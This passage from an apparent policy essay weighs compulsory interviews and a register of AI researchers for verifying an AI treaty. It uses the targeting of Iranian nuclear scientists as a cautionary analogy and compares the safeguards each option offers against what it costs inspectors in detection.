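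The Security Council published its sanctions list, so the names were public without a leak. In 2007 the list named Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist, alongside Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi-Davani survived an assassination attempt, became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011, and died in the 2025 attacks in a building where another scientist on the Israeli list lived. His prominence would have made him a target anyway, so the sanctions list probably did not cause his death. But his case shows that being named by an international body can remain dangerous for many years.

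Even unproven allegations of leaks can do great damage to inspections. Iran's parliament voted 221 to none to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors then left, according to Iran International. The alleged leaks were only one of Iran's grievances, which also included the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. A year later Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its enrichment sites, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, although Grossi said inspections would happen.

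Iran also moved most of the surviving scientists to safe houses and replaced those who taught at universities with people unconnected to the nuclear programme, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Iran International. A state that wants to protect its researchers therefore has an understandable reason to hide them, which is what a register is supposed to detect.

During the war, Israel threatened on social media to kill scientists, and it offered informants rewards and safety. An Iranian engineer who knows of a secret site must now consider that reporting it could get her colleagues and their children killed. This risk would weigh most on people who act from conscience, as most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's case studies said they did.

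Other governments collect such lists too. Iran's intelligence minister said his service had the names and addresses of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* notes that nobody could independently verify this. If states come to see AI researchers as they see weapons scientists, they would have good reason to steal a register that ranks the 140 people able to lead frontier training.

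### Whether the burden is justified

Advocates of compulsory measures can reply that these would affect very few people. The MIRI draft treaty estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If each gave two two-hour interviews a year, that would take 20,000 hours, about what ten people work full-time in a year. That is a small burden if it helps to expose a hidden programme that could give one government or company unchecked power, or build an AI that nobody can control.

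Societies already demand a lot from people in sensitive jobs. Bankers must report on their customers, and airline pilots take random drug tests. AI researchers are well paid and know their work is dangerous. Legislators could limit compulsory powers to two years, and courts could review each use.

A legal duty to report can help the engineer who reports, because she looks less disloyal than one who volunteers and may find it easier to explain herself to her colleagues. Researchers may face surveillance even without these measures. China already restricts some of them using lists that nobody outside the government can examine. An international register with published criteria and a right of appeal could be less arbitrary. Governments that cannot verify a handover may also turn to spying or threats, which have fewer safeguards.

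Critics can answer that a small group is also easy to harm. A specialist whom an inspectorate wrongly suspects may have only five or six possible employers, all of whom will hear about the suspicion. Time limits often fail too. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Court review protects people only where courts can rule against the government, so a treaty could impose the same duties on Chinese and American researchers while giving them very unequal protection.

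Critics also argue that a duty to report could make detection less likely. If each member of a secret team of 20 has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a year, there is about an 18 per cent chance that someone will report. If a duty tripled each person's chance to 3 per cent, but managers responded by telling only six people, the overall chance would fall slightly, to about 17 per cent. At honest laboratories, staff who expect inspectors to question them about every message may stop writing down doubts and half-formed ideas, which would hurt the laboratories and deprive inspectors of notes they often need.

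Some researchers would leave. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that China's exit controls may force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating. Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China has argued that incentives keep talent better than coercion, as Nusca reports. There are no figures yet on how many have left because of the controls. Researchers who value their independence seem most likely to go, and they are probably also the ones an inspectorate would have had the best chance of hearing from.

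The advocates' case is convincing for short interviews with the staff of a laboratory that has just made a handover. These interviews take each person a few hours, and inspectors have a specific question to answer. The case is much weaker for a permanent register, and weaker still for travel bans, which can take years out of people's careers and also obstruct the inspectorate.

### Safeguards and what they cost

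Most safeguards reduce what inspectors can find, though some cost very little.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Short published list of reportable acts | Trust and ordinary conversation | Misses violations that nobody foresaw |
| No use of compelled answers in criminal trials | Silence | Some violators may escape punishment |
| Independent lawyer at interviews | Fair treatment | Some people will say less |
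| Court approval before compelling anyone | Protection from arbitrary orders | Delay |
| Register without home addresses, in separate custody | Safety | Slower to trace a missing specialist |
| Expiry after two years | Privacy and career | A patient violator can wait |
| Pay during any employment limit | Livelihood | None, but it costs money |

**Interviews.** An interviewee's lawyer should not work for the laboratory, which would otherwise learn every question and answer. Keeping answers out of criminal trials is probably worthwhile even if it prevents some convictions, because an inspectorate gains more from finding a copy of the weights than from convicting the person who made it. Court approval is harder to accommodate, since someone can move a drive in an hour while inspectors wait for a judge. The agreement could let inspectors seal a storage room and preserve its logs immediately,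 but require a judge's approval before they compel anyone to talk.

An expiry date on compelled interviews can make a hidden team much less likely to be detected. If the team has 20 members, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it under questioning, stopping after two years instead of five lowers the chance of detection from about 63 to 33 per cent. Keeping a voluntary reporting channel open after the interviews end would recover part of the difference.

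An inspectorate may not need to see most of the names on a register of specialists. A separate office could hold the register and alert inspectors only when five or more listed specialists joined the same little-known employer. At Larkfield, this would reveal a dozen former colleagues at one obscure company. Larkfield could evade it by dividing them among three companies of four. The office could lower the threshold to three, but this would cause more false alarms because small groups of former colleagues often start companies together. Each false alarm would expose innocent people's names to inspectors and give a government that wanted the list another chance to obtain part of it.
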